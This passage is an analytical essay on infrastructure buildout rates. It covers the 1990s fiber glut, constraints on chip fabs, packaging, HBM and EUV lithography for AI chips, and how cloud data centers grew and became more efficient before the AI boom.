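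If the forecast had been right, the fiber boom would have been far too small. Even with the best equipment on every strand, the hundredfold increase in the worked example would have been only 1/250 of the predicted 25,000-fold growth. An investor who believed the forecast had good reason to think the country needed every network under construction.

Part of the problem was how UUNET measured growth. Galbi cites an account from inside the company that it chose to multiply the capacity of its links by their length. Extending a 100-mile network to 1,000 miles with the same link capacity would count as tenfold growth, even if customers sent no more data. Capacity times distance is a reasonable measure of a network's size, and the worked example above uses it, but it does not measure traffic.

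Few people could check the claim. Carriers knew roughly how much traffic was on their own networks but often kept the figures secret from competitors, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Market analysts had to estimate national totals from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate data. But the lack of good data is only a partial excuse, since Coffman and Odlyzko published their much lower estimate before most of the long-distance construction took place.

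Even the correct growth rate for the internet overstated the growth in demand for fiber, because most traffic in the mid-1990s was still telephone calls. Kraushaar very roughly estimated that American backbones carried up to 20,000 terabytes of internet traffic in 1996. Interstate telephone calls, converted to digital form, came to about 210,000 terabytes. If internet traffic doubled and calls stayed level, the total would grow by only 9%. Demand was growing quickly, but it wasn't accelerating as the builders thought. Galbi found that the capacity the regional Bell telephone companies sold on links between their offices grew by about 33% a year from 1995 to 1999, the same rate as from 1989 to 1994.

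### How much fiber stayed dark

Only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active in 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. In January 2002, the Seattle Times gave the same estimate for cable under city streets, often just yards from the buildings it was supposed to connect.

Some dark fiber is normal. In 1996, before the boom had really started, AT&T had lit 53% of its fiber miles, WorldCom 69% and Sprint 80%. Those companies had older networks and had been adding cable slowly. Qwest had lit 5.5%, because it had just begun. So a low percentage could mean that a network was new, that its owner had deliberately installed spare strands, or that it lacked customers. But ordinary spare strands alone can't explain a national figure as low as 5%.

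Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* discusses an even lower estimate from the time, by Merrill Lynch, that about 3% of available American capacity was carrying traffic. This is a different measurement and is harder to interpret. A strand carrying 12 gigabits per second is 60% full with the best equipment of 1996 and 3% full with the best equipment of 2000. If analysts count what a strand could carry with the newest equipment, utilization falls whenever the equipment improves, even if the amount of cable and traffic stays the same. Carriers also keep backup routes that sit idle until another route fails.

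Some analysts doubted that there was a glut. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported their view that most long-haul routes between major cities were filling up quickly, while fiber connections to homes and businesses were still scarce. They were right about the scarcity of connections to homes and businesses. Households with slow modems couldn't send enough data to fill a national network, however cheap long-distance transmission became. American farms had faced a similar bottleneck with electricity in the early 1930s.

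Prices show a similar pattern. On Band-X, an exchange where carriers traded capacity, a worldwide price index fell 63% between October 1998 and July 2000. But the average monthly price per megabit per second of circuits that local American telephone companies leased to customers fell only from $66 to $56 between 1995 and 2000. Exchanges handled only a small part of the market, so the Band-X figure isn't representative. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if companies had overbuilt long-distance links while local connections remained the bottleneck. This makes me fairly confident that the glut was real but did not extend to every part of the network.

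### The crash and its aftermath

Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* dates the crash to 2000, when investors realized that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded demand. Capital spending by telecom service companies then fell 60%, to $49 billion in 2002. It fell nearly 80% among the new local carriers and even more among the long-haul builders.

Many of the builders went bankrupt. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in early 2002. WorldCom filed later that year, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Equipment makers suffered too. Corning said that the global market for optical fiber halved in 2002 (*Optical fiber market waits to rebound*, 2003).

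However, Odlyzko points out that the total revenue of telecom service companies was still increasing, with data and wireless growing even as long-distance voice declined. The crash came from building and borrowing too much for a market that was healthy by ordinary standards.

Much of the fiber from the 1990s outlasted the companies that laid it and is still in use today. Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors and Verizon took over what remained of WorldCom.

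How long demand took to catch up is harder to estimate. If carriers had lit 5% of their strands and traffic doubled every year, they would need all of them after 4.3 years with unchanged equipment. But by 2004 the best systems could carry four times as much per strand as those of 2000, which would add another two years. This simple calculation puts the end of the glut around 2006 to 2008. It treats the country as a single cable, although some routes filled much earlier than others.

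Expert forecasts at the time were also vague. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected the glut to take a long time to absorb. Coffman and Odlyzko later thought that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. By April 2012, American companies were building new fiber again. Telecom Ramblings' *Optical Delusions and Illusions* (2012) argued that the companies were responding to paying customers this time, and that old fiber elsewhere could not serve customers on routes that had none.

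### How fast could they have built?

Annual fiber installation grew quickly. Fay's *Worldwide fiber and cable* reports that carriers and other buyers installed 31.5 million kilometers worldwide in 1996 and 44.1 million in 1998, and forecasts 67.2 million a year by 2002. Deseret News reported that companies had laid 100 million miles in the two years to mid-2001, an average of about 80 million kilometers a year. If that round number is accurate, annual installation passed Fay's forecast early and nearly doubled within about two years of 1998. Power plant construction had a larger relative increase around 2000, but it started from a slump, while fiber installation was already at a record.

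Lead times were also short for such large networks. Most of the carriers planning large national networks expected to complete their main routes by the end of 2000, less than five years after the Telecommunications Act. The carriers were repeating a fairly simple job thousands of times, often along existing paths. Many crews could work on different sections at the same time. A carrier could also start selling capacity between two cities before it reached the next one, whereas a half-finished power plant produces no electricity.

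This history doesn't establish a maximum speed, because construction slowed when the main routes were finished, customers were too few and credit had dried up. The factories that had supplied the boom sold only half as much fiber in 2002 as in 2001, so they could make more than customers wanted. Long-distance fiber miles grew by 1.50× a year, and a buildout with stronger demand might have sustained that rate for longer or exceeded it.

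The 1.50× rate is still a poor guide to how fast infrastructure normally grows when customers are eager. It applies to only one part of the fiber network, while total American fiber grew by about 1.18× a year in the first three years after the Act. Builders also raised so much money largely because investors believed in demand that did not exist. The record therefore shows how much construction crews and factories can deliver when almost every company can get financing. If lenders had known the true traffic figures, the industry would probably have built more slowly, even with the same crews and factories.

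## Semiconductor factories, packaging and memory

The fiber builders ran out of customers, and sales at the glass factories that supplied them soon fell by half. AI companies, by contrast, have mostly wanted more chips since 2023 than the world's factories can make.

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. A factory, or fab, builds layers of circuits on the wafer and cuts it into small rectangles, or dies. Logic dies calculate and memory dies store data. An AI chip combines logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a step called advanced packaging. Few companies can do any of these steps. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies and does most of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. All four companies depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

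### Silicon, transistors and dollars

The chip industry's growth rate depends heavily on what one counts. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, reports that suppliers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafers in 2025 (about 8 square kilometers), 5.8% more than in 2024. In 2000 they shipped about 5,550 million square inches, so annual growth since then has averaged only about 3.5%.

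Revenue has grown slightly faster. Worldwide chip sales rose from $204 billion in 2000 to about $630 billion in 2024, or 4.8% a year without adjusting for inflation.

Customers got far more for their money than either figure suggests, because each square inch now holds much more circuitry. Moore's law, an industry rule of thumb, is that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) on a chip doubles about every two years. If density grew at that rate, 1.41× a year, and area grew by 3.5% a year, the industry would make 1.46× as many transistors each year as the year before. Density has grown more slowly than that lately, and growth in memory shipments has slowed too. Makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, typically shipped at least 50% more bits each year in the 1990s and 2000s, but in recent years the increase has usually been under 25%.

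Wafer area reflects factory construction best of the three measures, but somewhat understates it. An advanced wafer goes through more steps than an older one, so it needs more machine time.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new AI computing power grew 2.5× a year. This was possible partly because AI uses so little of the world's silicon. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that filling a one-gigawatt data center with Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, would take about 61,000 wafers of advanced logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Together those wafers cover 25 million square inches, or 0.2% of the silicon wafer area the world used in 2025. He expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026, which at that rate would take about 4% of the 2025 total.

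AI chip production could therefore grow rapidly while the rest of the industry shrank. Wafer shipments peaked at about 14,700 million square inches in 2022, then fell 17% in two years as sales of phones and computers slumped. In October 2025, SEMI (2025) did not expect a new record until 2028. Growth has since picked up, to 13.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.4% in the second, according to two successive quarterly releases from SEMI (2026).

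### How a company adds a fab

A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. A chipmaker first needs a site with plenty of reliable power and water. It then puts up the building's shell and fits out a clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Dylan Patel says the air in a clean room changes completely every three seconds.

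The company then fills the clean room with machines that deposit material on the wafers, etch some of it away, clean the surface and measure the result. The most important are lithography machines, which shine light through a stencil to print the pattern of each layer. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which Rubin uses, needs about 70 printing steps. Around 20 of them require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength short enough to print the finest details.

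An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser, and focuses it with almost perfectly smooth mirrors. It takes ASML many months just to assemble and test each machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly the pieces to the customer and put them back together.

Even when everything is in place, many of the first dies don't work, and engineers spend months raising the yield, the share that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, so small errors add up. If a die had to survive 1,000 steps and each went right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the dies would work, compared with 90% if each step went right 99.99% of the time. Dylan Patel thinks Elon Musk, who wants to build a fab bigger than any in existence, could probably build a clean room in a year or two. Learning to make advanced chips in it would take much longer, because TSMC, Samsung and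 Intel have so much of the knowledge.

Getting a fab from announcement to volume production can take longer than construction alone. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It planned to spend more than $65 billion on three fabs at the site, or over $20 billion each. For comparison, *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts TSMC's capital spending at $150 billion over five years, which paid for two generations of manufacturing and the packaging lines for AI chips.

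In Epoch AI's model of the supply chain, manufacturers make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before. An order for more chips therefore takes about four months to fill, even at a working fab with spare capacity.

### Why chipmakers are cautious

These costs and delays produce a cycle of booms and busts. When chips are scarce, prices rise and several companies start building fabs. The fabs open at about the same time, two or more years later, whether or not customers still want the chips. By then each owner has already spent most of the cost of its fab, so it keeps the fab running even at prices that will never repay the investment. In 2001, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third.

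Memory makers suffer most, since one company's DRAM is much like another's. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Meanwhile, AI companies were developing models that work through long chains of reasoning. A model stores data in memory about all the text it is working on, so longer texts need more memory. According to Dylan Patel, memory prices took about a year to rise in response, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start new fabs. The fabs take two years to build, so the rise in demand, which some analysts had spotted in 2024, will not bring much new capacity until late 2027 or 2028.

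American utilities made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when they ordered power plants for demand that never came. Chipmakers who remember their own gluts would rather have too little capacity than too much. Dylan Patel says TSMC even prefers to give scarce capacity to ordinary computer processors over AI chips, because it expects demand for the processors to be steadier.

This caution compounds along the supply chain. AI developers ask for a certain amount of computing power, Nvidia plans for a little less, and its suppliers plan for even less. If four companies in a row each cut the forecast by 10%, the last will prepare for about two-thirds of what the first wanted.

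ASML is at the far end of that chain. In October 2025, its only guidance for 2026 was that it did not expect sales to fall below those of 2025 (ASML, 2025). A year later, its quarterly sales had risen from €7.5 billion to €11.7 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

### Packaging

Advanced packaging was the first part of the AI supply chain to run short. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

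TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below are outside estimates. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. Those for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The 2027 figure is a market rumor reported in Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The growth factors use the midpoint of each range.

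| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 (reported) | at least 200,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | 1.3× |

If the 2026 estimate is right, CoWoS capacity will have grown ninefold in three years. In the earlier histories of power and fiber, capacity grew that fast only from a tiny base. CoWoS also started small, and packaging is much simpler than making the chips. Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for the equipment, so TSMC can respond to a shortage within about a year if it has space for the machines.

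The number of chips grows more slowly than the number of wafers, however, because newer AI chips put more dies and memory in each package, so fewer packages fit on a wafer. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected packaging capacity to double each year but cut that to about 1.65× a year to allow for harder manufacturing.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to 80–85% and the shortage eased.

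The shortage of CoWoS packaging doesn't seem to have ended. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had some reason to stress demand for TSMC's product. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) also found packaging in short supply. Demand seems to have grown as fast as TSMC could add machines.

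### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is DRAM stacked vertically and placed right beside the logic die. Stacking lets it move far more data at once. A stack of the newest HBM transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of chip edge would transfer 0.06 to 0.13. A chip has to read the model's weights to produce each token, so with ordinary DRAM it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

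HBM sales grew 1.94×, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron estimates that Epoch AI uses. Sales also reflect any change in price. Dean cites reports that manufacturers expanded their HBM production lines 2.5× in 2024.

Each AI chip also needs more memory than its predecessor. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. If memory per chip doubles, manufacturers have to double HBM output to supply the same number of chips. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion between those years, and HBM made up about two-thirds of the increase.

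Epoch AI concluded that memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Part of the evidence is that the four designers used over 90% of both packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic.

Those percentages are better evidence of a shortage in packaging than in memory. Epoch AI divided packaging use by TSMC's estimated capacity, so a high share means that few machines were idle. For HBM, it divided by total sales. AI companies buy nearly all HBM, so their share of sales would be high even in a glut. The better evidence of a memory shortage is that all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

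Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, which fits the timing of the new fabs. Until then, manufacturers are looking for space in existing fabs. Micron bought one in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing output at their current sites.

Manufacturers can also divert DRAM production from phones and computers. Consumer devices used more than half of all memory, so there was a lot of production to divert. But a wafer made into HBM yields only a quarter to a third as many bits as one made into ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte for AI takes three or four from other customers. In March 2026, Dylan Patel forecast that this would contribute to a fall in smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, which would be unusually steep for such a mature product.

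### Advanced logic wafers

Logic wafers were easier to get at first because AI companies could outbid phone makers for them instead of waiting for a new fab. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers of the most advanced kinds (3 to 5 nanometers) over the twelve months that supplied 2025's AI chips. Only about 12% of them went to the four AI chip designers, so most of the supply was still going to other buyers.

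That option doesn't last long at AI's growth rates. If AI companies doubled their wafer use each year while total production grew by 15% a year, the expansion rate Dean assumed, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 63% in 2028. In 2029 they would need more than the entire supply.

Dean thought wafers very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, but the shortage came sooner. According to Dylan Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. By September 2026 Chen was reporting shortages of both 3-nanometer wafers and the newer 2-nanometer ones. AI's low share of the total was a little misleading, because designers cannot easily move a chip from one process to another, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google all wanted 3-nanometer capacity at about the same time.

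Dylan Patel doubts that AI companies could use older fabs instead, even though the world has a lot of 7-nanometer capacity and Nvidia's A100 used that process. His reason is that older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so the work has to be spread over more chips, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. To show how large performance gaps can be, he estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models up to 20 times as fast as its Hopper chips.

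But Hopper and Blackwell use closely related versions of the same process, so most of that gap must come from better design and networking. Some of those improvements would also work on a new 7-nanometer chip. Older fabs therefore look like a plausible source of extra capacity if computing power becomes valuable enough, although their chips would use more electricity and cost more to run.

### Lithography machines

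New logic and memory fabs both need EUV machines. ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 of the standard type in 2026. It planned to raise that number by 30% in 2027 and was considering another 30% increase in 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* rounds the resulting totals to 85 and 110 machines.

Those are annual additions. Dylan Patel estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the beginning of 2026. If they started with 275 and retired none, their stock would grow as follows.

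| Year | Machines added | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 1.24× |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 1.25× |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 1.26× |

Actual capacity should grow somewhat faster because each new model prints more wafers an hour, and ASML also sells upgrades for older machines. Even so, it is growing much more slowly than packaging capacity.

EUV machines are probably not the binding constraint yet. One machine can expose about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, which comes to 590,000 exposures a year. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 2 million exposures, counting both logic and memory, so supplying one gigawatt a year takes three and a half machines. The 340 machines expected at the end of 2026 could in theory support 97 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. That is almost five times what Dylan Patel expects the United States to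 install in 2026.

In 2026 and 2027, clean-room space is the tighter limit, since chipmakers have nowhere to put more machines. Dylan Patel expects EUV to become the main constraint around 2028 or 2029, once the new fabs are ready. ASML's order book is consistent with that. Euronext reports that nearly all of the company's expanded EUV capacity through 2027 is booked. In October 2026, ASML said its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to expand by more than the 30% it had discussed for 2028. According to Nordqvist, some customers were already interested in machines for 2029 and 2030.

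### Can AI companies buy their way out?

Dwarkesh Patel and Dean argued in 2025 that money should not be an obstacle to building more fabs, since Nvidia's profits for that year alone could cover three years of TSMC's capital spending. They spread TSMC's $150 billion of investment over five years, or $30 billion a year, and assumed Nvidia used 20% of the capacity. On these figures, Nvidia was turning about $6 billion a year of fab investment into $200 billion of revenue. They called this gap a "fab CapEx overhang."

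The comparison leaves out most of Nvidia's costs, including memory, which is more expensive than the logic dies, but the basic point still holds. Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt data center they supply costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data center would cost only 2.4% more. AI companies therefore have a strong incentive to pay for more capacity if suppliers are willing to sell it.

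In the March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel replied that ASML and its suppliers could not expand quickly at any price. Each EUV machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and the German company Carl Zeiss probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them. The work requires specialized skills, so Zeiss cannot hire a thousand more people and expect good mirrors the next year. Its own suppliers would have to expand too. Patel predicted that even with a very aggressive expansion, ASML would make only a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade.

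Four months later, ASML was considering 110 machines for 2028. It may not make that many, but the change suggests that Dylan Patel underestimated how much the supply chain could expand once customers committed. Morningstar reports that customers had begun making down payments, which gave ASML the confidence to increase production. Manufacturers had held back in large part because they feared a bust, and deposits shift some of that risk to the buyer, as they did with gas turbines.

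Dwarkesh Patel and Dean seem right about the late 2020s, and Dylan Patel about the next year or two. Buyers who offer more money in 2026 can get wafers diverted from phones almost immediately and packaging lines added in about a year, but they can't get a new fab finished before 2028. To have one ready in 2026, they needed to place deposits in about 2023, when memory makers were losing money and would probably have been glad to take them.

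Taking wafers from other customers is also a one-time source of growth. While AI's share of advanced wafers is rising, AI chip production can grow much faster than the number of fabs and machines. If that share rose from 12% to 50% over four years, AI's wafer supply would grow 1.43× a year from the shift alone. With total wafer production also growing 1.25× a year, AI's supply would grow 1.8× a year. Taking all the remaining wafers from phones and computers could then only double the supply once more, and further growth would have to come from new fabs and better chips.

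## Cloud data centers before the AI boom

A finished chip needs a data center, a building that can power and cool it. The technology industry had been building data centers for years, mostly for cloud computing, before AI companies began buying chips in bulk. A cloud company owns large numbers of servers, the computers that fill data centers, and rents them to customers over the internet. Amazon started renting out computing power in 2006, and Microsoft and Google followed. People in the industry use the term "hyperscalers" for these three companies and a few others that run very large fleets of servers, such as Facebook (now Meta).

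### How fast the cloud grew

In April 2015, Amazon (2015) published separate results for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for the first time. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called AWS a $5 billion business. AWS took in $1.42 billion in the last quarter of 2014, according to Digital Commerce 360, and $21.4 billion in the last quarter of 2022, according to Amazon (2023). Its quarterly revenue therefore grew an average of 1.40× a year.

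Hyperscalers' capital spending grew more slowly. It rose 43% in 2018, to almost $120 billion, for the about 20 companies tracked by the market research firm Synergy Research Group (*Hyperscale Operator Capex Jumps 43% in 2018 while Telco Spending Remains Flat*, 2019). Growth dropped to 1% in 2019 (Synergy Research Group, *Hyperscale Operator Spending on Data Centers up 11% in 2019*, 2020) and recovered to 16% in the first three quarters of 2020 (IEEE ComSoc, *Synergy Research*, 2020). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022 for a different set of companies. Combining the growth rates despite this difference gives roughly 1.22× a year from 2017 to 2022. The totals also include spending on things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses.

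The number of hyperscale data centers tripled between the start of 2013 and September 2019, when it reached 504, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research Group* (2019). Their power capacity grew slightly faster than their number because new sites were larger. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity Doubles in Under Four Years* (2021) found that the number of data centers had taken five years to double.

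Synergy Research Group counted 512 sites at the end of 2019 and 597 a year later, an increase of 85, but its *Microsoft, Amazon and Google Account for Over Half* (2021) reports that only 52 opened in 2020. Some of the increase probably came from changes in what Synergy counted, so the table below uses the growth that Synergy itself calculated.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates American data centers' electricity use for the federal government. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that manufacturers shipped 2.8 to 3.4 million servers a year to the United States from the mid-2000s through 2016. Shipments then rose to more than 6.5 million in 2022.

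| Measure | Type of figure | Period | Total increase | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS quarterly revenue | Sales | Late 2014 to late 2022 | 15× | 1.40× |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | Additions | 2017 to 2022 | 2.7× | 1.22× |
| Number of hyperscale data centers | Stock | Early 2013 to late 2019 | 3× | 1.18× |
| Power capacity of hyperscale data centers | Stock | Four years to late 2021 | Over 2× | Over 1.19× |
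| Servers shipped, US | Additions | 2016 to 2022 | At least 1.9× | At least 1.11× |
| Servers installed, US | Stock | 2014 to 2020 | 1.5× | 1.07× |

Revenue grew so much faster than the number of servers partly because customers were closing their own server rooms. In 2014, 20% of American servers were in hyperscale data centers or in colocation centers, where companies rent space for their equipment. By 2020 the share was 57%. Multiplying these shares by the total number of servers shows that hyperscale and colocation centers grew from 2.8 million servers to 12 million, or 1.27× a year, while the number elsewhere fell from 11.2 million to 9 million. As with the early electric utilities, some of the new suppliers' growth replaced capacity that customers had owned, so it overstates growth in the total number of servers.

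Operators also increased their stock of servers by keeping them longer. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the average server lifetime rose from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 in 2023. At a constant 5 million shipments a year, the longer lifetime alone would eventually raise the stock from 22 million to 28.5 million.

### Six times the computing on the same electricity

The amount of computing grew much faster than the number of servers. Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Science* in 2020. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances in the world's data centers multiplied by 6.5, or 1.26× a year. A compute instance is roughly one virtual computer running a customer's software. Data centers' electricity use rose only 6% over the same period, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours).

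Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists the main sources of the improvement. They fit together through a simple identity:

electricity = instances × servers per instance × electricity per server × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overhead use one watt for every watt the computing equipment uses.

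| Factor | Change, 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5× |
| Servers per instance | 0.2× |
| Equipment's electricity use per server | 1.08× |
| PUE | 0.75× |
| Total electricity use | 1.06× |

The figure for electricity per server is derived from the other four and includes storage and network equipment. It barely changed, although Koomey also reports that servers came to need only a quarter as much energy for the same computing. Engineers mostly used better processors to get more work out of each server rather than to reduce its power draw. So the fivefold drop in servers per instance came both from better servers and from running them closer to capacity.

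Companies often gave each application its own server, which then sat mostly idle. Virtualization let each server do more work by using software to divide it into several virtual machines that behave like separate computers. *Data center growth in the United States* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2018) assumes that servers in companies' own data centers averaged 10% of their maximum workload in 2010, compared with 40% in hyperscale data centers. It also cites estimates that 10–30% of American servers did no useful work.

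An idle server of that period still drew about 60% of its maximum power, so sharing servers saved a lot of electricity. A typical two-processor server drew 216 watts when idle and 365 at full load. Two of them, each 10% busy, drew about 462 watts together. One server doing both jobs would be about 25% busy, including 5 percentage points for the virtualization software, and would draw about 253 watts. This would use 45% less power and require buying one fewer server.

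Cooling improved too. Small server rooms typically relied on ordinary air conditioning, and one unit sometimes added humidity while another removed it. Large operators let their equipment run warmer and cooled it with outside air for much of the year. In 2010, a hyperscale data center had a PUE of about 1.25, compared with 2.6 for a typical server room.

Moving from server rooms to the cloud brought all these savings at once. In 2010, large data centers run by service providers used about a seventh as much electricity per fully used processor as small internal ones. The 2018 paper estimates that if efficiency practices had stayed at 2010 levels, American data centers would have needed nearly 170 terawatt-hours in 2020, more than twice its main projection of 73.

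Compute instances are an imperfect unit because a virtual computer in 2018 could do more than one in 2010. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the number of fully used processors in the United States nearly doubled between 2010 and 2017, while the computing they could do rose about tenfold, or 1.39× a year. The efficiency gain would therefore be even larger if measured in calculations instead of instances.

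### The gains that could happen only once

Processors can keep improving, although more slowly as Moore's law weakens. Most of the other gains have a limit. A server can't be more than 100% busy, PUE can't fall below 1, and a company can gain only once from closing its server room.

The 2018 paper projected that ordinary American servers would rise from 14% busy on average in 2010 to 28% in 2020, and that average PUE would fall from 1.9 to 1.51. Together, those changes would cut the energy used per unit of computing by a factor of about 2.5. Bringing every remaining server up to hyperscale standards, at 50% busy and a PUE of 1.13, would cut it by roughly another factor of 2.4. The real savings would be somewhat smaller, because busier servers draw more power.

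A 2.4-fold improvement would offset less than four years of growth at 1.26× a year. After that, eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 12%. AI data centers cannot repeat most of this improvement, because operators put AI servers in large, efficient buildings from the start.

### When electricity use began rising again

American data centers' electricity use had grown rapidly before the efficiency gains took hold. By the 2018 paper's estimates, it rose from 29 terawatt-hours in 2000 to 56 in 2005, growing by a factor of 1.14 a year. Growth slowed to a factor of 1.04 a year over the next five years and then almost stopped.

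The plateau ended in 2017. The 2024 report estimates that data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours of electricity a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Use therefore grew 1.13× a year from 2016 to 2018 and 1.18× a year from 2018 to 2023. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) slightly reduced the estimates for past years and put the 2024 total at 192 terawatt-hours.

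AI was only part of the reason. According to the 2024 report, AI servers with specialized chips used less than 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 and more than 40 in 2023, while conventional servers' use rose from about 30 to nearly 60. Even without AI, the growing number of servers would have ended the plateau. The AI figure for 2023 may be a bit high, because Smith and colleagues later reduced their estimates of how many AI chips shipped that year and how much electricity inference used.

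The laboratory's researchers had expected electricity use to stay flat through 2020. In a 2018 paper, they assumed that AI chips would make no difference, because only about 5% of the servers shipped worldwide in 2016 contained any graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. They warned that the plateau might be temporary, since efficiency would improve more slowly once most servers were in efficient buildings. In 2020, Koomey and colleagues still thought that known improvements could keep global electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing, which would have taken three years at the earlier pace, if industry and governments kept pushing for them. But the electricity use of American data centers more than doubled within five years.

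Electricity use had been flat because two fast-moving trends happened to cancel out, and a modest change in either was enough to end the balance. Forecasts that rely on a steady trend can therefore be wrong.

### How operators added capacity

Leasing was usually the quickest way to get space. A developer put up the outer building, or shell, and arranged its power supply, and the hyperscaler installed its own servers. At the end of 2020, more than 70% of hyperscale data centers were in buildings that the hyperscalers leased or their partners owned, according to Synergy Research Group. The leased share of capacity was lower, because the sites hyperscalers built for themselves were generally much bigger.

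Operators also built in stages. A large site has separate halls, each with its own power and cooling equipment, and hyperscale halls averaged about 30,000 square feet in the 2024 report's data. An operator could serve paying customers from one hall while builders worked on the next. It could also repeat a proven design and order equipment for several halls at once. Cloud companies therefore risked less on each forecast of demand than a utility building a nuclear plant.

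Some operators took over heavy industrial sites that already had a strong grid connection. In 2009 Google bought a closed paper mill in Hamina, Finland, and opened a data center there in 2011. In 2015 it announced plans to build at a coal plant in Alabama that was about to close, where it could reuse the power lines. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) says the largest data centers of the time needed more than 100 megawatts. That is within the range that big mills and smelters use, so old industrial sites were a good match, but far fewer of them could supply a gigawatt.

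A large data center typically took one to two years to build from the ground up, while fitting out a finished shell could take months. Facebook announced its first self-built data center, in Prineville, Oregon, in January 2010 and opened it in April 2011. Despite their size, the biggest AI sites have also gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

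Planning added to the lead time. At the end of 2020, Synergy knew of 219 hyperscale data centers in planning or construction, and about 55 had been opening each year. At that rate, opening all 219 would take about four years. This is a rough upper estimate of the lead time, since openings were likely to speed up and companies cancel some plans, but it suggests that many projects spent longer in planning than in construction.

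### Demand set the pace

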